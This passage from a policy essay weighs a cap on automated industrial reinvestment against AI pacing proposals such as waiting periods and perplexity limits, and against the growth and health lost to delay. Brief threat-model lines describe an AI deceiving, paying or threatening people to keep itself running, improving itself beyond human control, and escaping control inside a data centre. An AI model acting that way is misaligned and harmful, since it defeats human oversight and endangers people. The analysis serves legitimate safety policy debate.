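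A cap on automated production would be harder to sustain than the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s in one respect, because a cheater could gain more before its rivals reacted. A navy that started cheating in 1930 might have gained a few ships in that time, while an automated economy could double in size. But Japan resented being limited to a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, and a cap that covered both chips and heavy industry could avoid that grievance, since neither of the two powers under the cap would have to accept second place in both.

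Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, stopped trading those chemicals with non-members and, from the early 1990s, paid poorer countries' costs of switching to alternatives. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Members of an agreement to limit automated production could likewise refuse to sell chips and machine tools to countries that stayed out, and share medicines, energy technology and some permit revenue with those that joined. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a RAND strategy in which the United States would invest now in sharing AI's benefits and in technology to verify possible agreements.

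The ozone agreement was cheap to keep because chemical companies could sell substitutes. Nothing would substitute for several years of very fast growth, so the payments and penalties needed to hold countries to a limit would have to be far larger. Members might manage this if they controlled the supply of advanced chips and could respond to cheating within a few months. If a country could make its own chips and conceal a breach for a year, its rivals could probably not offer it anything worth more than a doubling of its industry.

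A limit would also need to keep domestic political support. The best time to agree on one is probably before anyone knows who would gain most from breaking it, because a government that was already ahead would have much less reason to sign. In 2026 the United States leads in computing and China in manufacturing, and neither can be sure which will matter more.

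## What would a limit prevent, and what would it cost?

A limit on reinvestment would mainly reduce dangers that grow with the number of factories and robots, such as a sudden shift in military power. It would do much less about AI that improves itself on existing chips, which many people consider the greater danger. A tight limit would also delay higher incomes and better health by years.

### The software-first objection

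If AI can build better AI on today's chips, a cap on factories might not slow the most dangerous step, which could be over before the first automated robot factory opens.

There are signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR found progress accelerating at Anthropic. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Outsiders can't check this judgement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

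One reply is that AI research still needs chips and electricity, and *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that automated industry will supply far more of both. The square-root rule mentioned earlier gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a cap cut the growth in computing from the recent 2.6-fold a year to 7% a year, research would run about a third slower than it would without the cap after one year, and at about a ninth of the speed after five.

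So the reply works if the intelligence explosion takes several years, but not if it takes a few months. Davidson and colleagues thought software alone had about an even chance of sustaining accelerating progress. If software alone can't, progress will depend on new hardware, and a cap that specifically covered chips could slow it a lot.

Another reply is that even a very capable AI could not take over without machines. If people still repair the power stations and data centres, an AI that got rid of those people would soon stop running. Slower growth in robots would keep human workers necessary for longer. But an AI might be able to pay, deceive or threaten people into doing the work, and it could do enormous damage without any factories.

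A limit on industry could make power more concentrated. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one country or company, while one that also involved chip design and production would spread it across many countries and industries. A cap that held back only the physical part would favour the software-only kind.

### Which dangers depend on factories?

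| Danger | Would a reinvestment limit help? |
|---|---|
| A country suddenly gains a large military lead | Yes, if its rivals are also under the limit |
| Robots replace manual workers within a few years | Yes |
| AI replaces office workers within a few years | Little, because existing chips could do much of the work |
| Regulators lose track of automated industry | Yes |
| A leader uses robots to seize power | Partly |
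| AI improves itself beyond human control | Little at first, more if progress comes to depend on new chips |
| Criminals use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons | No |

Oversight is a good argument for a limit. If the number of automated plants doubles every year and the inspection agency adds 10% to its staff each year, each inspector will have about 20 times as many plants to cover after five years. If the number of plants doubles every ten years, the inspectors can keep up. AI could do much of the inspecting, but regulators would be relying on AI to assess whether AI-run industry was safe.

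The case for a limit is weaker when the concern is seizures of power. A leader who wants to rule by force currently needs soldiers and police, who may refuse. The United States has about 2 million soldiers and police. If one robot can do the work of four people, half a million robots could replace them all. Denain and Rivière thought manufacturers could make at least three times that many humanoids a year by the end of 2030, before automated factories were common. A reinvestment limit might delay such a force, but rules on who may command armed robots would address the danger more directly.

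### Waiting periods

Two proposals from November 2026 would limit AI development itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human involvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's 14-day version is an experiment.

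The effect would probably be modest. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the same organisation and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that this falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing.

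Critics want much more than the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested a wait of perhaps nine months.

A waiting period for machines would be weak for a similar reason, since factories would keep running while new equipment stood idle. In an economy that reinvests everything and has a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year, a 90-day wait for every new machine would lengthen the doubling time only from ten months to about a year. A doubling time of ten years would require a 35-year wait. A reinvestment cap can slow industrial growth far more, but a waiting period is easier to check and affects the research that a reinvestment cap mostly misses.

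### Limits on capability

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI may become. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on a series of thresholds. A laboratory could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold, who would check compliance or any penalty.

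OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing evenly among eight possibilities. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

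Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on behalf of Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. It is easy to game, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

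Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could easily game a limit based on perplexity. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would assign that text zero probability. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, mainly because laboratories could improve a flawed standard over time.

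Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tries to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would be true of them, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

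### Would reinvestment be harder to game?

A developer can make a capable model score badly on perplexity by changing its training data. Hiding a factory is much harder, so a count of machines would be harder to fake than perplexity. The share of output reinvested probably wouldn't be, because an owner can relabel machines in the accounts.

A count of machines would still miss some improvements, as perplexity measurements do. Binder estimates that better use of existing techniques could nearly double the maximum growth rate, which suggests that a fixed cap on reinvestment would let through about as much improvement as a cap on perplexity.

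A limit on perplexity also has an advantage over any limit on inputs. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A perplexity limit would still apply if a company trained a better model on the same chips. But a company could get twice the work out of the same robots without breaching a reinvestment limit, so a regulator would also have to watch total output.

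### Where the effort would go instead

Owners who couldn't build more machines would spend more on designing better ones. A cap on production should slow the cost savings that come with experience, but a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that the link between experience and savings should depend on how intelligent the designers are. If AI engineers needed fewer prototypes to find the same improvements, a cap would slow those improvements less. The AI engineers would also compete with AI research for computing, which might slow that research a little.

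All this unused progress would become available when the limit ended. Tom Davidson worries about a similar build-up of computing, which he calls "dry tinder", according to *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*. Larsen and colleagues observe that almost every way of slowing AI creates such a build-up. They argue that slowing AI does more harm than good only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained.

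Suppose a cap holds industrial growth to 0.07 a year for ten years, so output doubles, while better designs raise the maximum growth rate from 0.8 to 1.6. If governments then removed the cap and owners reinvested everything, output could grow another 500-fold in under four years, compared with nearly eight at the old maximum. The cap would have delayed the fastest growth by about nine years, but people would then have half as long to cope with it. If governments raised the permitted growth rate by 0.1 each year instead of removing the cap, the expansion would take about ten years.

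Some of the backlog could be in people's homes. With a reinvestment cap of 8.7%, more than nine-tenths of net output goes to consumers. If a tenth of those goods were general-purpose robots, and a tenth of the robots wore out each year, households would own robots worth about a third as much as all industrial equipment after ten years. Owners could move them into factories as soon as the cap ended. A government could also requisition them in an emergency, which would worry its rivals.

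An exemption for the armed forces would be more dangerous. If military industry started at 3% of the automated economy and could grow at 0.8 a year while the rest grew at 0.07, it would be larger than the rest in under five years. A limit meant to prevent a sudden military imbalance would then have shifted investment from homes to weapons. Yet governments would probably resist a limit on arms factories more than any other part of the agreement. Exempting foreign-owned or foreign-based plants would similarly move the growth abroad.

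### Ten years of lost growth

A limit would make people richer at first, because owners would have to sell or give away what they couldn't reinvest. The table compares an automated economy in which owners reinvest half their output with one in which a cap limits them to 8.7%. Both start with net output of 100 units a year and a maximum growth rate of 0.8.

| After | Yearly consumption without the cap | Yearly consumption with the cap | Total consumed so far without the cap | Total consumed so far with the cap |
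|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 111 | 105 | 153 | 196 |
| 5 years | 369 | 129 | 799 | 546 |
| 10 years | 2,730 | 183 | 6,700 | 1,317 |

For a little over three years, people under the cap have consumed more in total than they would have without it. After ten years, they have consumed about 5,400 units less, or 54 times the economy's first-year output. If automated output began at $3 trillion a year, around a tenth of American GDP, the shortfall would be about $160 trillion at starting prices, or more than $450,000 for each American.

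The dollar figure exaggerates the loss in wellbeing, since a family's tenth robot is worth less to it than its first. For people who lack basic goods, the delay would matter far more. Binder considered tenfold growth the minimum for making everyone as well off as a wealthy American. If automated output started at today's level, that growth would take just under six years at a growth rate of 0.4, but 33 years at 0.07. A milder cap of 0.2 would take eleven and a half years, so most of the delay comes from making the limit very tight.

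The harm to health from a limit is harder to estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also says that medical advances could greatly extend healthy life. About 60 million people die each year. If new treatments would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a limit that delayed the treatments by a year would result in about 6 million more deaths.

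Much of this loss looks avoidable. Medical research needs laboratories, trials and computing more than steel mills, and drug factories are a tiny part of industry. A limit could exempt them at little risk, although some research may need large new facilities for experiments. The effect on energy is mixed. A net cap would allow a clean power station to replace a coal plant of the same value, but would delay cheap electricity for the hundreds of millions of people who have none. Without a limit, a fast-growing economy might burn a lot of coal and gas first.

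A limit would harm the sick, the old and the poor most, because they are least able to wait. People in poor countries would have little influence over a limit agreed by rich ones, and might not get a share of the early gains in consumption. Owners would lose much of their future wealth, but few would go without anything important. Manual workers would keep their bargaining power for longer.

### Can society absorb the growth?

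One argument for slowing down, made soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, is that delay sacrifices very little because economies take years to adapt to new technology. Students spend three to six years at university, people often stay in a job for five to ten years, and large public projects can take a decade. Until prices, training and firms have adjusted, a further advance brings no general benefit and adds unemployment, crime and other risks. On this view, society needs five to ten years to absorb an advance like ChatGPT, so releasing a much better model a few months later brings almost no benefit.

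The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) makes a looser version of the argument. It warns that great technological progress in a very short time would strain already fragile social institutions, and that market competition and debt push AI companies to hurry anyway.

If it takes five to ten years to adapt to each doubling of automated output, the right growth rate is between 0.07 and 0.14 a year. With a maximum growth rate of 0.8, that means capping reinvestment at 8.7–17%. The original argument was for a much looser limit on AI training, which would let the computing used in the largest runs grow by 58% a year. Applied to output, that would allow a doubling every 18 months. Neither limit is based on a measurement of how fast people can adapt.

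The best objection to the argument is that people can use a new advance without first absorbing the earlier ones. A firm that hasn't adopted GPT-3.5 can go straight to GPT-4 and retrain its staff once, just as many countries skipped landlines for mobile phones. Releasing the better tool early can therefore save effort as well as bring larger gains. The claim that excess growth brings no benefit is even less convincing for physical goods. A hungry family can benefit from more food without years of adjustment, and an automated factory doesn't have to wait for workers to retrain.

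History also suggests that societies can handle faster change than the argument implies. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, doubling about every seven years. The change was disruptive, but hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty. However, China could copy technology and institutions that other countries had already tried, and no country has ever doubled its output every year. The argument gives a good reason to think that disruption grows with speed, which supports some limit, but it doesn't show that a limit would have no downsides.

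### When would it be worth it?

How much a delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to make a person better off depends on how long it lasts and on who is waiting. The table shows the required reduction, assuming that without a limit there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that ends everything of value, and that if things go well, each year of life is twice as good as now.

| Years of life left | Risk after a one-year delay must be below | Risk after a ten-year delay must be below |
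|---|---|---|
| 15 | 17.9% | no reduction is enough |
| 40 | 19.2% | 10% |
| 80 | 19.6% | 15.7% |

For someone with 40 years left, the reduction in risk needed to justify a one-year delay is less than one percentage point, while a ten-year delay would have to halve the risk. Someone with 15 years left would lose from a ten-year delay even if it made AI perfectly safe, because most of the benefits would come too late. These numbers are only illustrative. Counting people who aren't yet born would strengthen the case for delay, while cures that greatly lengthened life would weaken it, particularly for the old.

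A reinvestment limit is worthwhile only if much of the risk comes from how fast industry grows. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, by the Institute for Progress, points out that the employees' letter on pacing rests on the assumptions that companies are close to automating AI research and that doing so would be dangerous. The case for limiting factories also depends on the assumption that slower growth in robots and power stations would reduce the danger. That seems likely for war and loss of oversight, but doubtful for an AI that escapes control inside a data centre. A reinvestment limit would therefore be much more useful alongside a limit on AI research than in place of one.

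A limit would have to start at the right time. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is probably near, accepts that anyone who doesn't think so should oppose plans to slow it. The same reasoning applies to automated factories, so a limit should take effect only once their growth passes a set rate.

A limit would most plausibly do more good than harm if it was fairly loose, covered military industry and the main rivals, exempted medicine, and ended gradually. Governments would also have to use the delay to make AI more trustworthy and prepare their institutions. If they did neither for ten years, they would face the same dangers from more capable machines.
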